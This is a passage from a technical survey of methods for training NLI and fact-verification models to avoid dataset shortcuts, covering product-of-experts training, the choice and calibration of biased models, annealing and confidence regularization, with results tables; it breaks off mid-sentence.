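The total loss is 90% ordinary cross-entropy and 10% contrastive loss. The next table compares DCT with PoE on MNLI, using the same biased model for both.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Probe accuracy, overlap | Probe accuracy, negation |
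|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 61.2% | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| PoE | 81.6% | 67.3% | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| DCT | 84.2% | 68.3% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Lyu and colleagues matched PoE's gain on HANS without its loss on MNLI, and made both features harder to extract than in ordinary BERT. When they replaced their selected pairs with random ones, accuracy on HANS fell to 63.2%, so the choice of pairs matters more than contrastive training itself. But a probe could still detect overlap 85% of the time. DCT therefore shows that a model can become more robust while encoding less of the shortcut, but doesn't show that the model must remove the shortcut to do so.

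The more recent *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with shortcuts based on topics. In restaurant reviews, for example, a sentiment classifier may learn to associate food with positive opinions. GPT-4o first labels the topic of each review. A small network then transforms the review's vector so that a topic classifier can no longer tell the topics apart. A second network is trained to reconstruct the original vector from the result, which penalizes the first network for discarding more information than necessary. Finally, a layer trained together with the sentiment classifier brings the original and topic-free vectors close together.

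CURE raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 78.8% to 83.5% on film reviews in which topic no longer predicted sentiment, and from 89.3% to 91.5% on reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Kocak and colleagues did not compare CURE with PoE or test it on NLI.

In their test without the reconstruction network, RoBERTa's accuracy on the business reviews fell to 79.8%, almost ten points below ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the first network had made all the vectors similar, which hid the topic but also destroyed the evidence about sentiment. He et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. had described this danger in 2019. It is probably greater in NLI, where a contradiction may depend on the word "not", than in reviews, where sentiment can often survive the removal of the topic.

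## Where does the biased model come from?

The main model learns little from examples that the biased model gets confidently right, so the choice of biased model determines what the method removes. If researchers know the shortcut, they can build a biased model that has access to nothing else. Otherwise, they need one that picks up shortcuts without guidance.

### Models built around a known shortcut

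The simplest way to isolate a shortcut is to hide part of the input from the biased model. The hypothesis-only and claim-only models described earlier do this, and they don't require a list of telltale words in advance.

Word overlap depends on both sentences, so Clark and colleagues described each pair with five features instead. The first two are yes-or-no features that record whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise and whether all its words occur in the premise. The third is the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. The last two use word vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together, to measure the average and the largest distance between a word in one sentence and its nearest match in the other. Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the label from these features. They made it give neutral and contradiction equal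 probabilities so that it would focus on separating entailment from the other two labels. With this biased model, PoE raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9%.

For Adversarial SQuAD, the biased model was the sentence-matching score described earlier. PoE raised the F1 score on AddSent from 42.5 to 44.4 when the sentence-matching score used all words, and to 47.2 when it ignored pronouns and numbers. Clark and colleagues ignored them because they knew from how the test was made that the distracting sentences never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. Part of the extra gain therefore comes from tailoring the biased model to the test.

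The method can also remove a shortcut only if the main model would otherwise learn it. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues removed either all questions about people or all questions about places from TriviaQA's training data, then tested on the kind they had removed. The biased model received only the output of the name tagger mentioned earlier. PoE raised accuracy on questions about places from 41.2% to 44.4%, but on questions about people only from 39.7% to 40.6%. They suggested that the main model has trouble telling people from organizations and other groups, so it had not learned to avoid people as answers even with ordinary training.

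### What the biased model should get wrong

He and colleagues proposed checking the choice of biased model by testing it on the challenge set for the shortcut, where it should fail if it has captured that shortcut. They compared three biased models, all trained on MNLI. The next table gives F1 scores for non-entailment pairs, averaged over the three forms of overlap in HANS. F1 combines the share of non-entailments a model finds with the share of its non-entailment predictions that are right. The last two columns give accuracy on ordinary MNLI data for two main models, BERT and the older network DA.

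| Biased model | Its own F1 on HANS | Debiased BERT's F1 on HANS | Debiased BERT, MNLI | Debiased DA, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 6.7 | 84.5% | 72.2% |
| Hypothesis only | 35.1 | 48.1 | 84.3% | 68.6% |
| Bag of words | 29.4 | 48.3 | 82.1% | 56.3% |
| Handcrafted features | 0.0 | 57.7 | 81.7% | 58.8% |

The model with handcrafted overlap features identified no non-entailments in HANS, and it produced the best debiased model. The same pattern appears in a second test, which adds a misleading negation to MNLI sentences by appending phrases such as "false is not true". The handcrafted model still had an F1 of 37.5 on entailments there, and using it for debiasing raised BERT's score only from 2.4 to 4.3.

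Debiasing with a hypothesis-only model raised BERT's F1 on HANS from 6.7 to 48.1, even though that model can't measure word overlap. A better score on HANS therefore doesn't prove that the biased model captured word overlap.

The last column shows the accuracy lost when the biased model also captures useful evidence. Some of the evidence in a bag of words is legitimate, but under PoE the main model gains little from learning it again. BERT can still use word order and context, so it lost only 2.4 points on MNLI. DA ignores word order and is essentially a bag-of-words model itself, so it has little left to learn once the biased model has accounted for the words. Its accuracy fell by 15.9 points.

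In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues suggested a way to keep some of this evidence. In visual question answering, the words "How many" show that the answer is a number, and a biased model may take over that harmless rule along with the harmful ones. They proposed keeping the biased model at test time only to rule out answers it gives a very low probability. The main model then chooses among the rest.

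### A small model as the biased model

All these designs require someone to find the shortcut first. Sanh and colleagues avoided this by using a weak learner, a model too small to learn the task well. They hypothesized that such a model would learn mostly shortcuts, because shortcuts are simpler than the task. They trained a two-layer TinyBERT with 4 million parameters on the full input, using the same training data as the main model. It reached 67% accuracy on MNLI.

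To find out what TinyBERT had learned, the researchers inspected 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these (43% of the 1,000) had a negation word in the hypothesis. In one example, the premise is that Jon "stood in silence" and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The label is entailment, but TinyBERT predicted contradiction. Words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to push it toward contradiction, a cue the researchers had not been looking for. TinyBERT had predicted entailment for another 51% of the examples, and in most of these (also 43% of the 1,000) the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words.

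These percentages would be more informative if Sanh and colleagues had also reported how many MNLI pairs overall share five words, since many pairs of long sentences do. TinyBERT's behavior on HANS is clearer evidence. The next table shows the results, averaged over six runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 46.7% |
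| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| BERT, PoE with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |

TinyBERT followed the overlap rule almost without exception. PoE training more than doubled BERT's accuracy on the pairs where the rule is wrong (non-entailments), from 26.7% to 56.4%. But accuracy on the pairs where the rule is right fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, so overall accuracy on HANS rose by only about six points, from 62.4% to 68.8%. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about three points. The gain on non-entailments was also uneven. The debiased model reached 74.6% on the lexical-overlap form but only 35.7% on the subsequence form.

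PoE did not improve accuracy on MNLI hard, which targets cues in the hypothesis, even though TinyBERT had clearly learned some of those cues. In question answering, PoE raised F1 on AddSent only from 54.0 to 54.9 and lowered it on ordinary SQuAD data from 88.7 to 83.1. Adding the ordinary loss to the PoE loss improved both scores, so Sanh and colleagues suspected that TinyBERT learns more useful information from SQuAD than from MNLI.

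### What happens when the biased model is too strong

Sanh and colleagues then repeated the MNLI experiment with larger biased models, up to one with 41.4 million parameters. As the biased model grew, the main model's accuracy on HANS non-entailments at first rose, while its accuracy on MNLI fell slightly. With the largest biased model, the main model scored 97% on HANS non-entailments, but only 3% on HANS entailments and 28% on MNLI. The 97% is weak evidence of successful debiasing, because a model that never predicts entailment for overlapping sentences would score 100%. Overall, the main model was right on half of HANS, no better than the overlap rule, and did worse than random guessing on MNLI.

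Their explanation relies on the gradients. A larger biased model has a lower loss and gets more of the training examples right with high confidence. Those examples give the main model almost no gradient. The biased model's confident errors become rarer, but each one still produces a large update, so a small and unusual part of the data dominates the training.

A simple calculation shows how this could push accuracy below chance. Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, and the biased model gives one label 0.99. If that label is correct, a gradient of size 0.01 raises its logit, and if it is wrong, a gradient of size 0.99 lowers it. One error therefore cancels 99 correct predictions, so if 1% of such predictions are wrong, the main model learns nothing from them. If 2% are wrong, the main model learns to avoid whatever label the biased model favors,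 even though that label is right 98% of the time. Sanh and colleagues did not test this account directly, but it is consistent with a model that almost never predicts entailment when the words overlap.

The biased model still needs to be weaker than the main model when the two are trained together, as Clark and colleagues did in 2020. They gave the biased model at most half the parameters of the main one. When they used the same architecture for both, the results were often worse than with ordinary training. The model meant to learn the simple patterns often matched or beat the main model on in-distribution data, which suggests that it had learned complex patterns too.

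### Choosing a biased model for each shortcut

How well a biased model works depends on the shortcut as well as the model's size, because some shortcuts are harder to learn than others. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared biased models of different sizes on several known shortcuts. For each shortcut, they trained the biased models only on examples that contain it, then trained a main model with each one. They kept the biased model whose main model did best on a challenge set of examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. The next table shows the main model's accuracy on three of these challenge sets.

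| Biased model | Claim alone (FEVER) | Evidence alone (FEVER) | All hypothesis words in premise (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 88.1% | 28.6% |
| Simple classifier | 87.8% | 94.2% | 38.9% |
| BERT-tiny | 86.9% | 96.0% | 45.3% |
| BERT-base | 89.8% | 93.9% | 37.8% |

The simple classifier is logistic regression for MNLI and a small neural network for FEVER. BERT-base worked best for the claim-only shortcut and BERT-tiny for the other two, although some of the differences are no larger than the variation between the three runs. BERT-base is more than twice the size of the biased model that made Sanh and colleagues' main model collapse, but it didn't cause a collapse here. The restricted training data is a likely reason, since it left the biased model less to learn besides the shortcut.

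Combining the best biased model for each shortcut gave 70.6% accuracy on HANS, compared with 67.1% for logistic regression and 63.1% for ordinary training. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.8% to 81.5%. On FEVER-Symmetric, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 69.1%. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER data also rose, from 86.1% to 93.3%, which is strange because debiasing usually lowers it or leaves it about the same. Zhao and colleagues did not explain this, so the FEVER results should be treated with some caution.

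Accounting for more shortcuts doesn't always help. Including a biased model for negation sometimes lowered accuracy on HANS, which has no examples of the negation shortcut. The selection procedure also requires a challenge set for each shortcut, so it can't be used when the shortcuts are unknown.

### A full-size model trained on few examples

When the shortcuts are unknown, another way to weaken the biased model is to train it on less data. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, concurrent with Sanh and colleagues' work, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used BERT-base for both the main and biased models, but trained the biased model on only 2,000 examples from MNLI, or 500 from QQP. They relied on the tendency of large pretrained models to learn surface patterns first.

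Stopping early was not enough, because after one pass through 5,000 examples the model gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4, barely more than an even split among three labels. A biased model that uncertain hardly changes the main model's gradients. Three passes through 2,000 examples made it much more confident. Utama and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the number of examples and passes so that, on training examples it has not seen, the biased model is right 60% to 70% of the time and gives more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. This rule uses only training data, so it doesn't require a challenge set.

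With PoE, the biased model from Utama and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.5%, slightly above the 67.9% from Clark and colleagues' overlap features. But it lowered accuracy on MNLI more, from 84.5% to 80.7%, compared with 83.0% for the overlap features. Utama and colleagues suggested that their model identifies more examples as biased, which leaves the main model with less to learn from. On PAWS, the F1 score for non-paraphrases rose from 17.6 to 69.4, while the score for paraphrases fell from 48.7 to 44.1.

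### Shortcuts or merely easy examples?

Some of the examples a weak model gets right are easy for legitimate reasons. If weak models learned only real facts about language from those examples, PoE would discourage the main model from learning those facts and would remove no shortcuts. The best-controlled evidence that weak models do learn shortcuts comes from Utama and colleagues, who planted one in MNLI. They added a number to 30% of the training hypotheses, and in 60% to 90% of those cases the number stood for the correct label. They made two test sets from the same sentence pairs, one with the right number in every hypothesis and one with a wrong number. Early in training, BERT's accuracy reached 100% on the first and fell almost to 0% on the second. The pairs were otherwise identical, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

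Natural shortcuts don't allow such a clean comparison, but the results point the same way. TinyBERT's accuracy was 20 points lower on MNLI hard than on ordinary MNLI data, while BERT's was less than 8 points lower, so the small model depended more on cues in the hypothesis. Utama and colleagues also trained ten versions of their biased model with different random seeds and training samples. They divided MNLI's development data into easy and hard examples by whether a simple model based on a known shortcut got them right.

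| Shortcut used to divide the data | Biased models, easy examples | Biased models, hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis alone | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The gap was similar across runs, so the models reliably learned both shortcuts. In one further run, the model learned nothing and guessed at random, which is easy to notice and fix by drawing a new sample.

However, the biased models scored 56% to 59% on the hard examples, far above the 33% expected from guessing. They had therefore also learned a good deal that the overlap shortcut can't explain, and some of it was probably real evidence.

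The biased model's confident errors can also include mislabeled examples. Sanh and colleagues compared their examples with Data Maps, a 2020 method that sorts training examples by how a model's predictions for them change during training. The examples that TinyBERT got confidently wrong fell in the "hard-to-learn" region, which contains many mislabeled examples. PoE strengthens the updates from all of these examples, including the mislabeled ones.

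### Keeping the biased model biased

Several later designs are meant to stop the biased model from learning the task. Ghaddar and colleagues attached their biased classifier to the third layer of the main model, because BERT's lower layers mostly represent words and grammar. The classifier adds only half a million parameters and trains alongside the main model. Their method reweights examples instead of multiplying probabilities, but it faces the same problem of getting a suitable biased model.

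The method also reweights the biased classifier's training examples. If the main model gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, the method multiplies the biased classifier's loss on that example by that probability. This reduces the influence of difficult examples on the biased classifier, especially early in training.

Without this step, the biased classifier learned more than the biases. Its accuracy on FEVER's training data rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the share of examples that it got confidently right rose from 16% to 28%. On MNLI, it gave the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.77 for a pair in which one sentence says that a man's knees were bothering him and the other says that he was "in tip-top condition", even though no negation word or shared phrase indicates that answer. With the step, the probability fell to 0.0. The main model's accuracy was also lower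 without the step, by 6.6 points on HANS and 1.7 points on MNLI.

*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* traces part of the problem to the softmax function. Because the probabilities must sum to one, evidence against two labels counts as evidence for the third. The biased model may confidently predict "neutral" for a pair with no negation and little overlap just because the pair lacks the cues for the other labels. The paper therefore replaces the single biased model with small yes-or-no classifiers called bias experts, one for each label (entailment, contradiction and neutral in MNLI).

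Each expert also concentrates on the shortcuts for its own label. An ordinary TinyBERT first gives the correct label of each training example a probability $q$. The loss for an expert then has the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} q^{\alpha} & \text{if the example has the expert's label,}\\ (1-q)^{\alpha} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The entailment expert gives more weight to entailments that are easy for TinyBERT and to other pairs that are hard for it, such as non-entailments with high overlap that look like entailments. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used for MNLI, the effect is moderate. An entailment with $q = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.98, and one with $q = 0.1$ gets 0.63. Larger values of $\alpha$ lowered the main model's accuracy on both MNLI and HANS. Finally, softmax combines the experts' outputs into the probabilities that PoE needs.

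The main model reached 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. With three ordinary biased models in place of the experts, it reached 67.9% and 83.1%. Separate experts without the weights gave 70.0% on HANS, and the weights without separate experts gave 68.5%, so each part helped, but less than both together. The main model also reached 68.1% on FEVER-Symmetric and 58.1% on PAWS. QQP has only two labels, so splitting the task made no difference and any benefit came from the weights. On MNLI's training data, the experts were more confident than Sanh and colleagues' TinyBERT on examples that fit the shortcuts and less confident on examples that contradict them, as a biased model should be.

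### Removing the counterexamples

A more drastic way to make a model biased is to remove from its training data the examples that contradict the shortcuts. Reif and Schwartz (2023) measured how strong this effect is in *Fighting Bias with Bias*. They wanted a harder test for main models and did not use the result in a product of experts. In one version, they grouped MNLI's training examples by the similarity of a trained model's vectors and removed every example whose label differed from the most common one in its group, which left 79% of the data.

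After training on the remaining examples, RoBERTa-large got 2.9% of HANS non-entailments right, compared with 56.5% after training on all of MNLI. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 55.7%, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the drop. A large model can therefore become almost as biased as TinyBERT if its training data contains few counterexamples. According to the bias-experts paper, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this idea to train a biased model for debiasing.

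The main model, by contrast, has to be trained on those counterexamples. Reif and Schwartz also applied Utama and colleagues' method, in its reweighting form, to the reduced data. On test examples that contradict the shortcuts, accuracy was 50.5% without debiasing and 50.7% with it. Ordinary training on all of MNLI gave 71.9%. Putting back 20% of the removed examples, without debiasing, closed about half of the gap between training on the reduced data and training on all of MNLI.

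## How confident should the biased model be?

Two biased models can predict the same label for every example and still produce different main models, because the product uses their probabilities. The best main model's output is proportional to the true label probabilities given the full input, divided by the biased model's probabilities. If the biased model is too confident, the division overcorrects for the shortcut, and if it is not confident enough, part of the shortcut remains in the main model.

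In the earlier two-label example, the correct label has odds of 21 to 1 given the full input, which is the product of 9 to 1 from the shortcut (a probability of 0.9) and 7 to 3 from the task evidence. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.9, its odds are 49 to 1. The main model is left with odds of 21 to 49, a probability of 0.30, so it chooses the wrong label even though the shortcut and the task evidence both point to the right one. If the biased model gives a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, the main model is left with odds of 21 to 4, a probability of 0.84, and keeps part of the shortcut. The next table adds the case where the shortcut points to the wrong label.

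| Biased model's probability for the shortcut's label | Main model's probability for the correct label, shortcut right | Main model's probability for the correct label, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 (accurate) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

With the overconfident biased model, the main model learns the shortcut in reverse. If every input had evidence of this strength, the main model would always choose the label the shortcut points away from. Its accuracy on data like the training set would be 10%, compared with 70% for a main model trained with an accurate biased model.

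### Two theorems about calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that labels it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Its calibration error is the gap between its probabilities and how often it is right. Xiong and colleagues proved two theorems about how the biased model's probabilities affect the best main model. They stated both for two labels and noted that more complex versions hold for more than two.

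One theorem considers a group of examples to which the biased model gives the same probability. Once the calibration error passes a threshold, robustness can only get worse as the error grows. Robustness here means how often the main model gives the same answer as the task evidence alone. The theorem assumes that the two labels are equally common, that the shortcut and the task evidence are independent given the label, and that the shortcut's true probabilities in the group lie within a limited range.

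The threshold is higher if the task evidence is always strong. In the two-label example, the main model predicts the label supported by the task evidence whenever the biased model's probability for the shortcut's label is between about 0.79 and 0.95. If the probability of the supported label based on the task evidence were only 0.55 instead of 0.7, that range would shrink to 0.88–0.92. Calibration therefore matters most when the task evidence is weak.

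The other theorem is about in-distribution accuracy. It compares the main model with an ideal predictor for the training distribution, which always chooses the most probable label given the full input. The two disagree on an example exactly when the biased model gives the ideal predictor's label a higher probability than the full input does. If $P$ is the label's true probability given the full input and $b$ is the biased model's probability for it, the best main model chooses this label when

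$$\frac{P}{b} > \frac{1-P}{1-b},$$

which simplifies to $P > b$. This result doesn't require the shortcut and the task evidence to be independent. The 0.98 case is an instance of it. The full input gives the correct label 21/22, or about 0.95, which is less than 0.98, so the main model changes its answer.

Even an accurate biased model causes some changes of this kind. When the shortcut and the task evidence disagree, the shortcut's label has a probability of 0.79 given the full input, but the biased model gives it 0.9, so the main model switches to the other label. Debiasing is meant to cause these switches, and they lower in-distribution accuracy even when the biased model is calibrated. Calibration can only prevent the additional switches that overconfidence causes.

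### Calibrating the biased model

Xiong and colleagues found that real biased models were poorly calibrated. On MNLI, the word-overlap model and a "shallow" BERT trained on 2,000 examples were overconfident, while the hypothesis-only model was underconfident. The researchers therefore tried two standard methods of correcting the biased model's probabilities before training the main model.

Temperature scaling divides the biased model's logits $w_k$ by a single number, the temperature $T$:

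$$\tilde b = \mathrm{softmax}(w / T).$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With two labels, for example, a temperature of about 1.77 turns 0.98 into 0.9. People usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out training data. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the labels, so its accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes temperature scaling as the simplest of the methods it tested and often the most effective.

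Dirichlet calibration, which Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, introduced, is more flexible:

$$\tilde b = \mathrm{softmax}(W \log b + c).$$

For three labels, $W$ is a table of nine learned weights and $c$ is a list of three learned numbers. The method can therefore correct each label differently and change which label gets the highest probability. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $W$ has $1/T$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $c$ is zero. Xiong and colleagues left out $c$ and penalized large off-diagonal weights to prevent overfitting.

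Neither method needs a challenge set. Xiong and colleagues fitted the Dirichlet calibrators by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, averaged their predictions, and chose the penalty strength by in-distribution accuracy. Dirichlet calibration lowered the calibration error of the overlap model from 9.83 to 4.47 and that of the claim-only model for FEVER from 7.11 to 1.73. Temperature scaling lowered them only to 7.70 and 6.23. The next table shows the main model's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

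| Biased model | Test set | Ordinary BERT | PoE | PoE, temperature | PoE, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | MNLI | 84.2% | 82.8% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| Word overlap | HANS | 61.2% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Shallow BERT | MNLI | 84.2% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| Shallow BERT | HANS | 61.2% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI | 84.2% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Hypothesis only | MNLI hard (classifier) | 76.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
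| Hypothesis only | MNLI hard (word patterns) | 72.6% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Claim only | FEVER | 87.1% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Claim only | FEVER-Symmetric | 56.5% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 65.9% |

Dirichlet calibration raised the score on FEVER-Symmetric by 3.9 points, about three times the standard deviation between runs. The gain of 2.6 points on HANS with the overlap model is less certain, because the standard deviation was 3.4 points before calibration and 1.5 after. However, DRiFt, which uses an equivalent loss, gained similar amounts (3.3 points on HANS and 3.4 on FEVER-Symmetric). Some of the model selection for HANS also used the test set.

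Better-calibrated confidence may not explain all of the improvement from Dirichlet calibration. The method also raised the overlap model's own accuracy on the training data from 54.8% to 69.9%, so it changed many of the model's predictions. Temperature scaling changes only confidence, and with the overlap model it added 1.0 point on HANS and 1.1 on MNLI.

The results on MNLI fit the theorem about in-distribution accuracy. Calibration raised the main model's accuracy when the biased model had been overconfident and lowered it when the biased model had been underconfident. Xiong and colleagues also varied the temperature by hand from 0.7 to 1.5 and found that accuracy on MNLI improved as the biased model became less confident. The FEVER results are harder to interpret because the development set has a different mix of labels from the training set.

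Calibration made almost no difference on the hard set of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggested that this was because the set depends on that particular classifier's errors. With learned mixing and the overlap model, calibration lowered accuracy on HANS from 65.5% to 63.2% with temperature scaling and 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration. Xiong and colleagues pointed out that their theorems don't cover learned mixing, because its trainable weight changes which biased model is best. The weight also multiplies $\log b$, so it can undo temperature scaling exactly, as when doubling it cancels a temperature of 2. The drop with temperature scaling may therefore be noise, since the standard deviations were 3.7 and 2.7 points.

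The gains were also inconsistent in image classification. Xiong and colleagues suggested that people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether one sentence entails another. If so, the task evidence is stronger for images, and calibration errors do less harm.

### Setting the strength with an exponent

Calibration aims for accurate probabilities, but researchers can also weaken or strengthen the biased model on purpose. The simplest way is to raise its probabilities to a fixed power $\gamma$:

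$$e_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k^{\gamma}}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j^{\gamma}}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ works like the weight in learned mixing, except that it is the same for every input and the main model can't change it. An exponent of $\gamma$ is equivalent to a temperature of $1/\gamma$, so the hand-set temperatures above correspond to exponents from about 1.43 down to 0.67. In the two-label example, with an accurate biased model and an exponent of 0.5, the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.88 when the shortcut is right and 0.44 when it is wrong, so it still follows the shortcut when the two kinds of evidence disagree.

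The exponent adds no computation, but it is hard to choose. In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide because the shortcut still works on that data, so an exponent of zero may score highest. Choosing a good exponent requires some examples on which the shortcut fails, or a substitute for them.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) developed such a substitute in image classification in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*. They train a simple classifier on features from a network that learned without labels, then use its predictions in place of the missing shortcut labels, both to correct the main model's loss and to choose settings, including the biased model's temperature. The resulting accuracy was competitive with or better than that of methods that used real shortcut labels for validation. The approach still depends on the biased classifier capturing the right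 shortcut.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* recommends an exponent of 1.5, but this offers little guidance for choosing $\gamma$ because the exponent is for the paper's reweighting formula and its comparison of exponents is simulated.

### Annealing

Utama and colleagues lower the exponent gradually during training, so that the main model eventually learns more from the examples that the biased model gets right. At step $t$ of $T_{\max}$, the exponent is

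$$\alpha_t = 1 - (1-a)\,\frac{t}{T_{\max}},$$

which falls in a straight line from 1 to a final value, $a$. They used 0.8 for all tasks, which turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.85 by the end of training.

With PoE and the shallow biased model, annealing raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% and lowered it on HANS from 68.5% to 66.8%. On PAWS, the F1 score for non-paraphrases fell from 69.4 to 59.8, while the score for paraphrases rose from 44.1 to 47.4. Scores on FEVER and FEVER-Symmetric each rose by half a point.

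Utama and colleagues tried final values of the exponent from 1 to 0 on QQP, using reweighting instead of PoE. Scores on PAWS fell as the final value was lowered, and at 0 they matched those from ordinary training. A model can therefore learn the shortcut late in training, even after the method has discouraged it for most of the run. They recommended moderate values such as 0.6 or 0.8. Annealing requires no extra computation, and they didn't use any challenge set to choose the final value for their main experiments.

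Utama and colleagues made their biased model overconfident on purpose, because they believed that overconfidence helped to identify biased examples. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Dirichlet calibration of the same kind of model raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MNLI and 1.7 on HANS. It recovered at least as much in-distribution accuracy as annealing did, and annealing lowered accuracy on HANS. The underconfident model that Utama and colleagues had rejected was unsure of most of its predictions, whereas a calibrated model can still be very confident about the examples where the shortcut is reliable.

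### Adding the ordinary loss

The mixed loss that Sanh and colleagues used, described earlier, is another control on debiasing strength:

$$L = L_{\text{PoE}} + \lambda L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.3.$$

In the two-label example with an accurate biased model, this loss is lowest when the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.86 if the shortcut is right and 0.53 if it is wrong. An underconfident biased model at 0.8 would produce similar values. The next table shows the results with TinyBERT as the biased model.

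| Test set | Ordinary BERT | PoE | PoE and ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% |
| HANS, entailment | 98.1% | 81.1% | 94.5% |
| HANS, non-entailment | 26.7% | 56.4% | 41.4% |
| FEVER | 85.6% | 82.0% | 85.3% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 55.1% | 60.0% | 57.9% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 88.7 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| AddSent (F1) | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.8 |

The added loss restored much of the model's reliance on the overlap rule, although average accuracy across the two halves of HANS fell only from 68.8% to 67.9%. On non-entailments, the model lost half of the accuracy it had gained from PoE. The trade-off was milder in question answering. When Sanh and colleagues increased the weight of the added loss from 0.1 to 1.9, F1 rose from 85.4 to 88.1 on SQuAD and fell only from 56.7 to 55.1 on AddSent.

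The added loss requires almost no computation, but its best weight depends on the task, and tuning on in-distribution data alone favors a large weight. When Sanh and colleagues tested SNLI-trained models on other NLI datasets, they chose the weight using each dataset's development set. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* later reused 0.3 for three tasks.

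### Confidence regularization

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed an alternative that uses no product. An ordinary BERT model, the teacher, first learns the task from the training data. The method then softens the teacher's probabilities $t_k$ according to the biased model's probability for the correct label, $b_y$, and trains the main model to match the result:

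$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-b_y}}, \qquad L = -\sum_k s_k \log p_k.$$

In a task with two labels, if the teacher gives the correct label 0.95 and the biased model gives it 0.9, the target for that label falls to 0.57. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability near zero, the teacher's prediction hardly changes. The main model still learns from every example, but it is trained to be less confident on those the shortcut alone could solve.

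Softening never changes which label the teacher ranks first. A main model that matched its targets perfectly would therefore predict the same label as the teacher on every training example. This helps explain why the method reduces in-distribution accuracy so little. Any gain on a challenge set must come from how the softer targets affect predictions for new inputs.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | PoE | Confidence regularization |
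|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| HANS | 61.1% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| FEVER | 85.8% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 57.9% | 61.7% | 60.5% |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 96.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |
| PAWS, non-paraphrases | 9.8% | 49.9% | 19.8% |

Confidence regularization matched PoE's accuracy on HANS without lowering accuracy on MNLI. Part of its gain on HANS is unrelated to the shortcut, because training on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities alone raised accuracy there to 64.4%. Confidence regularization also reduced the main model's calibration error on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4, compared with 7.7 for PoE.

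The method was much weaker than PoE on non-paraphrases in PAWS, and it slightly lowered accuracy on QQP itself. Utama and colleagues attributed the drop on QQP to the strength of the shortcut there. The overlap model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of QQP's training examples, while only 12% of its predictions on MNLI are that confident. Most of the softened targets for QQP are therefore close to an even split and give the main model little to learn from. Adding 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data raised the method's overall accuracy on the remaining PAWS examples to 77.1%, compared with 71.6% for ordinary BERT trained on the same data.

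Confidence regularization has no strength setting, so it needs no data for tuning one. However, it requires first training a second full-size model, the teacher.

### Choosing the loss by token attributions

All these controls treat an example as biased if the biased model gets it right. But the main model may reach the same answer from different words, as two of the three authors had argued in earlier work. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, therefore compared which words the two models rely on. For each token, they multiplied its input vector element by element by the gradient of the predicted label's logit, and took the length of the result as the token's attribution score. The cosine similarity of the two models' lists of scores, $\rho$, is between 0 and 1. It determines the balance between the PoE loss and the ordinary loss:

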